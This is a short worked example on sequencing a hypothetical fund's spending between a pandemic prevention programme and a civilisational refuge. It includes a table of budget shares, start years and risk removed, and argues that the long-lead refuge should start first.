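Suppose a fund has $1 billion to spend over thirty years. Engineered pandemics carry a 10 per cent risk of ending civilisation, spread evenly over years 11 to 30, because the tools to make them won't be widely available until year 11. A prevention programme costs $900 million, takes five years and would halve that risk. A refuge costs $100 million and would save civilisation in a fifth of the pandemics that still happened, but it needs twenty years of trials and building, one stage after another.

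The prevention programme can start in year 6 and still be ready before the danger begins. By then, the fund will have a better idea of which pathogens to worry about. Work on the refuge has to start now so that it opens after year 20, when about 2.5 points of risk remain. It will remove a fifth of that, or half a point. If the fund waits until it has finished the prevention programme in year 10, the refuge will open after year 30 and remove none of the risk.

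| | Share of budget | When to start | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 90% | Year 6 | 5 points |
| Refuge | 10% | Now | 0.5 points |

The fund should begin with the refuge, although prevention gets nine times as much money and removes ten times as much risk. It still has to choose the two projects together before ordering them, because choosing projects one at a time can miss the best combination. If the danger began next year instead, prevention would have to start at once, and the refuge would have to wait until the fund had money to spare.
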